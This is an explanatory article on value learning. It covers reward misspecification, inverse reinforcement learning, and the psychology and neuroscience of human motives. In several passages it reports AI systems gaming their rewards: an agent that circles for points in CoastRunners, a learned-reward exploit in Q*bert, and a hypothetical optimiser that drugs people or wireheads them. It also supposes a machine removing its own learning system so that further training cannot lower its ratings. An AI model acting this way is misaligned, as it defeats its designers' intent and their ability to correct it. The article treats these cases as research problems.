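# Learning human values from behaviour and building human motives into AI

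## Why human values are hard to write down as a goal

Value learning aims to have an AI system learn what people value and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed, hand-written goal. The field draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It also borrows from economics, psychology and moral philosophy, because the machine has to learn about people. Related research builds human-like drives, such as hunger or concern for others, directly into the machine. Both approaches respond to the fact that the goal designers write down is usually a poor summary of what they wanted.

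### A robot that fetches coffee

Suppose a designer rewards a household robot for one thing only, bringing coffee quickly. Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a small standard vocabulary:

- A *state* $s \in S$ is one full arrangement of the house: where the robot stands, where the cup is, whether the vase on the side table is whole.
- An *action* $a \in A$ is a move open to the robot, such as driving forward or gripping the cup.
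- The *transition* function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number for each step, here 10 for handing over the coffee and 0 for everything else.
- The *discount* factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Here it is 0.9 per step, so haste pays.
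- The *return* $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ adds up the discounted rewards, and $J(\pi) = \mathbf{E}[G \mid \pi]$ is its average under policy $\pi$.
- The *regret* $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ is how far a policy falls short of the best one, $\pi^*$.

("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.)

Now suppose the robot can take two routes from the kitchen. The short one delivers the coffee at step 3 but knocks the vase to the floor at step 1. The long one delivers at step 5 and breaks nothing. Their returns under the written reward are 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90, so the best policy takes the short route, and a robot that took the long one would have a regret of about 1.39. If the owner values the breakage at −20, the short route is worth 7.29 − 20 × 0.9 = −10.71 to the owner, and taking it has a regret of 16.61 under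 the owner's values. The robot chose the short route without malfunctioning, because the written reward gave the vase a weight of zero, and at that weight saving two steps justifies any amount of damage.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a real example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

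Patching the reward with a penalty for the vase, then one for the cat, and so on, rules out one bad solution at a time but leaves the machine maximising the same thing. Soares illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have a powerful machine maximise what it detects. The easiest way for the machine to get a high count is to make a vast number of tiny animatronic dolls. If the designer insists on real humans, the machine can score well by drugging them. If the designer also forbids drugs, the next best option is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

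### Preferences, motives and values

"What the owner wants" is also a loose phrase. The owner picks coffee over tea, and that is a preference: a ranking of one option above another. A motive or drive is what pushes the person to act, perhaps thirst, a craving for caffeine or the habit of a cup at eight. A value is what the person holds to be worth pursuing, such as health. Someone who is trying to give up coffee may reach for the cup anyway, with the drive and the value pulling in opposite directions, and human motives come in many layers between bodily need and considered ideal. (Reinforcement learning has its own technical use of "value", for the return an agent can expect from a given state.)

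Economics mostly works with preferences, because an observer can record choices without knowing the reasons behind them. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that this also makes preferences a bad definition of value. In a test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays, one with two treats and one with five, and receives the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand the rule. A learner that inferred preferences directly from choices would conclude that the children prefer fewer treats.

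Sotala's other example is a change in American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. Knowing only that people had favoured unlimited ownership upwards, and not why, would have been useless for that decision.

Gabriel also objects on moral grounds that people prefer things that harm them, that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had little often learn to want little. He takes values to be, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. In practice, he adds, designers would have to align a machine with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. People can be mistaken about value, so studying what they do cannot by itself establish what a machine ought to do. That seems right, but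 behaviour is still evidence about values, and most of the methods need only that.

### How long is the shortest description?

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argued that no simple design will be enough, and recommended detailed learning from human values instead. His later encyclopaedia entry, *Complexity of value*, uses "complex" in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, a term from information theory for the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. A million digits of π look patternless, but a few lines of code can print them, so their complexity is low. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

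The thesis is that even the shortest description of human values is long. More exactly, a developer could not write any short goal into a machine, without further reference to people, and get acceptable results. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail under strong optimisation. For example, a little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so a weak happiness-maximiser might promote freedom. A powerful one would look for a more effective method and end up setting brains to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

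The entry separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that values consist of many independent facts. Incompressibility is the claim that no elegant principle generates those facts. Fragility is the claim that a small error in specifying values can lose all of the value. If a full specification took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because the missing part required that someone be conscious to enjoy the result.

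Yudkowsky offers a counting argument for the incompressibility of human values. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes (the true proportion is nearer one in 10²⁴). But this holds for strings drawn at random, whereas human values were produced by evolution and culture, and a simple process can have a long and intricate output. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared, but excludes such programs because they would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking species. The counting argument is therefore weaker than it seems. Frankena's list and the long record of one-line proposals, like Hibbard's, that failed on inspection are better evidence.

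Even if the thesis is true, it does not show that machines will be hostile, or that a short goal must fail for a weak machine with a narrow job. It also does not show that values are unlearnable, because it covers only goals that developers write in directly. It exempts what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, where the machine consults people or models them. Language models may already have absorbed much of the description of human values from human text. The claim that value is fragile is the least secure part of the thesis. Katja Grace later asked, in the title of a reply, "But exactly how complex and fragile?", and a 1,000-byte thought experiment cannot answer that. The idea is still discussed, though. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a related view, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that the best ones would.

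### Learning the goal

If nobody can write the goal down, the machine can treat it as unknown. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave this idea a formal statement. The agent carries a pool of candidate utility functions $U$, each of which scores a complete history $h$ of observations and actions, and it has a rule for how probable each candidate is given that history. It then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

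It averages over the futures an action might lead to and, within each future, over what the right goal might be.

Suppose the coffee robot gives 70% probability to "only speed matters" and 30% to "the vase matters too". The short route then has an expected score of 0.7 × 7.29 + 0.3 × (−10.71) = 1.89, against 5.90 for the long one. The robot therefore goes round the vase, even though it rates the vase as probably unimportant. It would do the same for any probability above about 8% that the vase matters.

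The weak point is the term $P(U \mid h)$, because the agent's own actions are part of $h$. The post *value learners and wireheading* explains Dewey's rule with a drone that can carry a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. If the drone's rule treated its landing place as evidence of where the owner wanted lunch, every delivery would count as correct. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls the general failure "thinkful wishing", which means adjusting the goal to fit the facts, as when someone decides that the grapes they can't reach are sour.

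Petersen also questions whether anything can learn a *final* goal, one it pursues for its own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, but only as a means to winning. Learning requires a measure of error, and whatever supplies that measure seems to be the real final goal. Petersen discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer, which is to give the machine a fixed final goal whose content it doesn't know, such as maximising the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine can then revise its beliefs about the goal without changing the goal itself. This is probably enough for practical purposes, but somebody still has to specify what counts as the envelope.

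Soares describes the problem less formally and adds the requirement that the system be built to pursue what people value as well as learn it. Humans know that sex evolved for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without guilt. A machine could similarly understand what its makers intended and have no motivation to act on it. This also applies to language models, since a model that can describe human values accurately need not act on them.

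Soares suggests that the obvious way to teach a machine values is to train it on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, as programmers teach a computer to recognise cats. But the machine may learn the wrong feature of the examples. In an old machine-learning parable, a classifier that seemed to spot tanks hidden among trees had learned to detect the weather, because the photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one. Examples of happy and suffering people might likewise teach a machine to value things that look and sound happy, as with Hibbard's dolls. Labels can also lose their meaning as the machine learns. If programmers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, and the machine later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer recognise anything as carbon. A machine that expects further training to lower its present ratings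 might also remove its own learning system. Soares had no full solution to any of these problems.

### Copying a person or inferring the reward

Soares's alternative to labelled outcomes is for the machine to model a person and infer what that person wants. The best-known technique of this kind is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A simpler technique, behaviour cloning, copies what the person did without needing a theory of what they wanted. It fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions by minimising $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

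Copying recorded behaviour is limited because the recordings cover only the states the person visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that a slightly misaligned grasp can put the robot in a position that appears nowhere in the data, where it has nothing to copy, and further errors follow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver, whose turns a cloned policy reproduces, while a system that learns the driver's preference for roads with few stop signs can plan a route through a town the driver never saw. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

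Experiments support this, though a learned reward does not always transfer to new surroundings. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the experimenters learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forward, then disabled its two front legs, which made the old gait useless. A new policy trained on the learned reward came close to expert scores in all five trials. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learned reward can be just as tied to its surroundings as a copied policy. If it rewards the coffee robot for turning left at the stairs, because the kitchen was on the left, it will misdirect the robot in a house with the kitchen on the right. When they made the reward depend only on states, their method far outperformed a pure imitation method in changed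 environments and did about as well in unchanged ones.

The other attraction of inferring a reward is that a machine might outdo its teacher. An owner who dawdles on the way to the kitchen still wants the coffee, and a robot that grasped the aim could drop the dawdling. Standard IRL does not deliver this, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations were already nearly optimal, dawdling included. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got round the problem by adding information. They took 12 recordings of mediocre play in each of eight Atari games, ranked them from worst to best, and trained a reward function to give higher totals to the better-ranked play. A program trained on that reward beat the best recording in seven games:

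| Game | Best demonstration | Trained on the inferred reward | Copying the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

In Hero, the program scored nothing. In Q*bert, the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly, and the program got its huge total from a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recordings, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The trick happened to score points, but a bad reward could just as easily have led to worthless behaviour.

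*Physical AI* notes that copying human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed. But copying a person exactly can be harder than the task requires. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a setting in which a learner can earn as much reward as its teacher even though it cannot clone the teacher. For example, if any clean mug will do, a robot doesn't need to predict which one its owner would have taken.

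Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour raises two problems that copying the behaviour avoids. The learner must assume something about how the reward turns into actions, and even perfect knowledge of the behaviour is consistent with many different rewards, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) stresses.

Behaviour is only one kind of evidence about human motives. People also choose between options, explain themselves, write things down and answer questions. One way to give a machine human motives is to infer them from all of this evidence. The other is to start from whatever gives people their motives. Sotala points out that organisms cannot observe their own lifetime reproductive success, so evolution could not make them maximise it directly. Instead, evolution selected reward functions for things that tended to accompany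 reproductive success, and each animal learned the rest. A designer could similarly give a machine drives like the human ones and let it learn its values from experience. The designer would be betting that the drives take far less writing than the adult values that develop from them. This approach is also strongly subject to Soares's warning that an agent built around something that merely correlates with good behaviour in humans is likely to end up with very strange incentives.

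## How human motives arise and drive behaviour

Designers who want a machine to infer human motives, or to have similar ones, need an account of where motives come from and how they lead to action. Psychology and neuroscience suggest a rough causal order. People start with innate drives. Experience of reward then gives value to other things, repetition turns some actions into habits, families and neighbours pass on norms, and reflection yields goals that a person would defend if asked. The boundaries between these kinds of motive are partly a matter of convention. The evidence also gets thinner towards the end of the list, because experimenters can switch on hunger in a mouse but have no comparable way to induce an ideal.

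A small act can involve every layer. Suppose Ruth, who has not eaten since breakfast, unwraps a sandwich on the train home, notices the man opposite looking at it, and gives him half.

### Hunger and its rivals

Hunger is one of the best understood drives. When the body runs short of energy, a small group of cells called AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, becomes active in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* reports that well-fed mice ate as if starved when experimenters stimulated these cells, and that adult mice stopped eating and died when experimenters destroyed them. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa*, a review of eating disorders, reports that stimulating the cells when no food is available is unpleasant for the animal and triggers food-seeking actions it has learned.

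Drives compete because an animal often can't satisfy two at once, as *Need-based prioritization of behavior* stresses. They also change one another. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice that had fasted for 24 hours showed less anxiety than fed mice. Activating AgRP neurons lowered anxiety in fed mice, and silencing them weakened the effect of fasting. A model that added a fixed score for food to a fixed score for danger would miss this effect, because hunger also changes the score for danger.

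Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues (2019), in *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, found little sign in four studies with 795 participants that hunger makes people less generous. Most people expect it to make someone like Ruth less generous, and a fifth study, with 197 participants, confirmed that people hold this belief. In the largest study, the researchers approached 363 people outside a cafeteria before or after lunch. Hungry and fed participants scored almost the same (21.5 and 22.0) on a standard measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff. Across all the tasks in which the other person could not respond, hunger reduced generosity by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

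Very young children will also give food away shortly before a meal. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Cortes Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) had a stranger drop pieces of fruit onto a tray in front of 19-month-olds, then try and fail to reach them. In a control group, the stranger threw the fruit there on purpose and did not reach for it. When their next feed was due, 9 of 24 infants handed fruit over, compared with none of 24 in the control group. With no planned delay, 14 of 24 did so, compared with 1 of 24 in the control group. The delay was mild, with infants tested an average of 2.2 hours after eating instead of 1.3, although they did eat the fruit on more of the trials. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* fairly objects that the test is more like helping an adult retrieve a dropped object than sharing. Together, the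 studies suggest that a few hours' hunger makes food more attractive but doesn't determine what a person does with it, so Ruth's gift is poor evidence that she wasn't hungry.

### Values learned from reward

Nobody is born wanting a sandwich in a paper wrapper. The wrapper acquires its pull because food has followed it before. Reinforcement learning models this with a value function $V(s)$, the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. At each step the agent compares its prediction with what happens next:

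$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the *reward prediction error*, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose eating is worth 10 to Ruth, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and she has never seen this wrapper. The first time, she expects nothing, so the error is 10 and the wrapper's value rises to 5. The second time, the error is 5 and the value rises to 7.5. After many meals, the value is close to 10 and the error is close to zero. If the wrapper is then empty, the error is about −10 and the value drops. A cue that reliably comes one step before the wrapper, such as the shop's sign, gains a discounted value of about 9.

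*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how closely the firing of some brain cells matches $\delta_t$. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported on monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger long associated with reward. Between 55 and 80% of the cells fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

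Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone added later, because the food is expected and the prediction error is zero. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

The formula still leaves out a lot. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, with no reward at stake. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) shows that mice learned more from each reward the longer they had waited since the last one. The total they learned over a fixed period did not depend on the number of cue-reward pairings,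 whereas standard models predict that more pairings bring more learning.

### Wanting, liking and the taste of salt

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued that dopamine produces *incentive salience*, the pull that makes a reward or its cue hard to ignore. They call this pull "wanting" and call pleasure "liking". They rejected the popular view that dopamine produces pleasure after reviewing the evidence and testing rats that had lost most of their dopamine. Researchers judge liking from a rat's face and paws. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes something sweet, and gapes when it tastes something foul. Berridge and Robinson also denied that dopamine drives reward learning, but the experiments with added cues are evidence against this position.

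Berridge and Aldridge put the distinction in economists' terms. Wanting is a form of *decision utility*, which drives a choice, and *experienced utility* is how the outcome feels. Choices are direct evidence only of decision utility. An addict can crave a drug that no longer gives any pleasure, and a machine that treated craving as a measure of benefit would supply more of the drug.

Bodily state affects both wanting and liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth when we are cold. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) asked whether a new bodily state could make an animal want something it had only ever hated. Each time a lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into a rat's mouth. The appearance of a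 second lever was followed by sugar water, and that of a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They took no new interest in the other two levers. Until then, the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them less, again without their having tasted the strong solution since.

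A stored value that changes only through experience can't do this, because the lever's stored value was negative. Robinson and Berridge use a modified formula,

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

in which $r_t$ is what the animal has learned about the cue and $\kappa$ stands for its present state. In the state in which it trained, $\kappa = 1$, so $\log \kappa = 0$ and the learned value stands. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage raises $\kappa$ to 150, the first term becomes −2 + 5 = 3. (Multiplying −2 by a positive $\kappa$ could never make it positive.) The boost has to be specific to salt, or the control lever would have become attractive too. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brought back the sensation of saltiness, without its old unpleasantness, and that the brain valued the sensation afresh.

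The experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure more clearly than from liking, because over 80% of the rats also made "liking" faces at the lever. Dopamine's role is also uncertain. Brain activity rose most sharply in the nucleus accumbens, a region rich in dopamine, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking the dopamine receptors there left rodents' appetite for salt intact.

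In older tests, rats short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again while deprived. They had no lever in front of them that signalled salt and had to choose an action by remembering what it had led to. If people are similar, the sandwich in Ruth's hand may tempt her in a way that the thought of dinner at home does not, even if dinner would be better.

### Habits and reflexes

Ruth may do some things without weighing outcomes. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects faces and movement before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Her eyes may have gone to the man's face before she had any reason to look. And if she grew up splitting food with a brother, she may have torn the sandwich in two before thinking about it.

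To test for habit, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food worthless to it, for example by pairing it with sickness, and see whether the rat keeps pressing when pressing no longer delivers food. A rat that is planning should stop. After very long training, rats tend to keep pressing, and *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cites such experiments as evidence that habits are partly independent of the goal's value.

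Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mice that could build habits of this kind. The mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. In one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine behaved like the reward prediction error. In the striatum's tail, it behaved like an *action prediction error*, the gap between the action a mouse takes and how predictable that action was from its past behaviour. If a left turn was 80% predictable, turning left produces an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This signal shrank as the mice settled into a routine and grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but it did not change when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. Triggering it artificially made the mice more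 likely to repeat the same action. Because such a signal would make a habit of any action, their model also relies on the reward prediction error to select actions worth repeating.

Habits can mislead a machine that infers rewards from behaviour. If Ruth cuts her food in half out of habit, a learner that explains every action by a reward will infer that she prefers it cut that way.

### What children absorb from other people

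Ruth's gift also depends on what she grew up seeing as normal. In the experiments with fruit, whether the stranger reached for it accounted for 19% of the variation in giving. Having siblings and coming from a culture that emphasises ties to others accounted for another 10%. The samples were small, and the experimenters did not record social class.

*The Socialization of Cultural Values and the Development of Latin American Prosociality* (Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff, 2025) reviews 60 papers and proposes that five values underlie the high rates of helping among Latin American children. *Simpatía* is warm, cheerful sociability that avoids conflict. *Respeto* is considerate conduct towards others, *familismo* is duty to the family and *cariño* is affection. *Acomedirse* means noticing what needs doing and doing it without being asked. Children seem to learn these values largely by watching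 adults and joining in, but also through touch, large households and sayings such as *haz bien sin mirar a quien*, "do good without considering who benefits".

*Caregiver Simpatía Predicts Latino Children's Prosocial Behavior* (Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff, 2026) tested one of these links with 100 children aged four to seven and their caregivers in a park in Los Angeles County. The caregivers rated 18 statements about *simpatía*. Each child then chose between getting one sticker only for themselves and getting one for themselves and one for another child. In the quarter of families with the lowest caregiver scores, 52% of children chose to give, compared with 74% and 69% in the middle quarters and 96% in the highest. The association remained after adjustment for age, gender, the mother's education, economic insecurity and language.

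These children lost nothing by giving, so the result is only loosely relevant to sharing food while hungry. It is also a correlation, and since 93% of the caregivers were the child's mother or father, inherited temperament could explain part of it. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff acknowledge that the children may have been trying to behave properly in front of an adult.

Customs also differ over who should receive. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) found some bias towards relatives among the children of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. But most pairs who shared did so in both directions, related or not, whereas the man on the train is unlikely to repay Ruth. Culture may also remove moral intuitions. Sotala reports a suggestion by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that children begin with the capacity for many and lose the ones their culture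 neglects, much as they lose the ability to tell apart sounds that their language doesn't distinguish.

### Goals a person would defend

If the man asked Ruth why she gave him half the sandwich, she might reply that nobody should go hungry. People have wants about their own wants, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Ruth may want the whole sandwich and also want to be someone who shares.

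How often such goals cause behaviour is disputed. Haidt argues that moral reasoning usually follows the judgement it seems to support. In one of his stories, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most readers condemn them at once, and some cite the risk of birth defects even though the story rules it out. Ruth's principle might similarly be an explanation she found afterwards. But Haidt accepts that reasoning influences judgement when intuitions conflict, as when abortion feels wrong to someone who thinks of the fetus but right when they think of the woman. A machine that heard Ruth's principle would therefore have evidence about her motives, but not proof. Research into causes can't settle whether the principle should outrank the craving, because that is a moral question.

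### Three lists of motives

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp counted seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) lists them as seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has its own circuits, mostly beneath the cortex, and much of Panksepp's evidence came from stimulating those regions in animals and observing how they behaved. Hunger is not listed separately because seeking serves the search for food as well as other kinds of exploration. Other researchers, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that emotions correspond so neatly to circuits.

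The psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things every society has to manage: people's biological needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival of the group. In 1992 he published a test of these values in 20 countries. People rated 56 items, such as "equality" and "social power", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz correlated the items and plotted them so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. The values fell roughly into a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while those on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

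Surveys in some 80 countries have since produced much the same circle, though mainly with teachers and students. In most countries, people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The questionnaire worked less well in some places where people had little schooling, so Schwartz and colleagues wrote a more concrete one based on short portraits of people, which recovered most of the circle in South Africa and Uganda. This is good evidence that people in many cultures see the same trade-offs between values, but not that they resolve them in the same way or act on the values they report.

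In 2010, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues rebuilt Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs around the problems human ancestors had to solve to leave descendants. Their levels, roughly in the order they appear in life, are immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. Later levels overlap earlier ones without replacing them, so parents still need food. They removed Maslow's "self-actualisation" from the top because, they argued, art and learning often bring status and mates. Critics objected that people pursue such things for their own sake, whatever their evolutionary origin. In a later survey of about 7,000 people in 27 societies, participants cared more about family than about finding a mate.

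| List | What earns a place | Main evidence | Where Ruth's gift might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | A brain circuit that mammals share | Brain stimulation and animal behaviour | Care |
| Schwartz | A guiding principle that people recognise | Questionnaires | Universalism, which covers strangers |
| Kenrick | A recurring problem for survival or reproduction | Evolutionary theory and human development | Affiliation or status, against physiological need |

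The lists differ mainly because they count different things, so a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. Only Panksepp's list includes play, and only Schwartz's includes tradition. A machine that described people in Schwartz's terms could record that Ruth cares about strangers, but not the hunger she overrode.

### Two definitions for a machine

Sarma and Hay break human values down into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They propose giving a machine the mammalian part, based on Panksepp's systems, as its starting assumptions before it learns by watching people. Better starting assumptions should let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes in the process.

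Sarma and Hay give the hard case of a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that expected mammals to form attachments would look for signs of affection between the family and the cat, and might need only a few. But Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm the same animal can be both companion and food. Which it is at a given time depends on custom and the family's history with the animal, which the robot can't get from the mammalian part of the definition and still has to learn.

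Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts between cultures will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, Thai food may suit both. It is harder to think of a similar compromise for two families who disagree about whether animals are food.

Sotala defines values as mental concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The good or bad feeling attached to each concept represents the value the brain has learned to assign to it. This feeling spreads back from an event to whatever leads up to it, so after an assault, just thinking of the street where it happened can bring fear. The feeling can also outlast the reward that created it, so a person can come to value friendship for its own sake. The definition can account for the salt experiment because Sotala expects the feelings to change with the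 state of the body.

Addiction is harder for the definition to explain. Sotala can represent the wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but this doesn't explain why the person keeps taking the drug. Sotala acknowledges the gap and suggests filling it with separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward. The definition also prioritises liking over wanting, on the intuition that cravings without enjoyment matter less. Sotala calls this a conjecture. It may well be right, but it is a moral judgement about which motives count, and a machine using the definition would adopt that judgement too.

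### Specialised modules or signals that steer learning

Researchers also disagree about how much evolution directly specifies human motives. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that it supplied many specialised modules, each suited to a recurring problem such as avoiding predators or catching cheats. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but correctly when it is a social bargain with the same logical form and the task is to catch someone who took a benefit without giving what was required in return. Critics reply that people also do well with rules about permission and safety, and that a lifetime of dealing with rules could produce the same results.

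The rival view is that evolution produced a general learning system and innate signals to train it. The *Asterisk* essay presents AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's version. In his account, the cortex and several other regions learn from experience, while the mostly hardwired hypothalamus and brainstem determine what the animal finds rewarding. Squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but on this account their innate signals differ, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to manage friendships.

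The essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory would put most of the innate detail. It also describes young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to an older tutor's song. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. An innate reward system can thus depend on something as complicated as a comparison with a remembered song.

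The evidence from cell types doesn't settle the question, because specialised modules might lie in the same regions. Byrnes, who holds the rival view, expects hundreds or perhaps thousands of innate signals rather than a few simple drives. Both sides therefore accept a great deal of innate detail, but they disagree about whether it consists of ready-made skills or guidance about what to learn.

If Ruth's generosity rests on modules, a designer who wanted to build a machine like her would have to write each one. If it rests on innate signals, the designer could write only those and leave the rest to learning, but the machine would then need something like her childhood, perhaps including a brother.

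## Inferring a reward from what people do

A machine can learn people's motives by inferring them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this using demonstrations, a model of the environment and a behavioural model. Demonstrations are recordings of the states people were in and the actions they took. The environment model gives the likely results of each action, and the behavioural model is an assumption about how a person's reward turns into actions. IRL outputs a reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions.

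Most IRL algorithms search in a loop. They pick a candidate reward, calculate how a person with that reward would behave, compare the result with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward to bring the two closer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that calculating the behaviour takes a lot of computation, because it means solving a whole planning problem for every candidate reward.

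### A commuter with two roads

Suppose a commuter takes the scenic road to work on 73% of days and the fast road on the rest. A learner that assumes people always take the best option would have to infer that the commuter values the two roads equally, since someone who preferred one would never take the other. But equal values wouldn't explain why the commuter takes the scenic road 73% of the time.

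Boltzmann rationality is the usual way round this. It makes better actions exponentially more likely but never certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the person's *sensitivity* to differences in it. With $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. (The formula comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used it to relate the energy of a state to its probability.)

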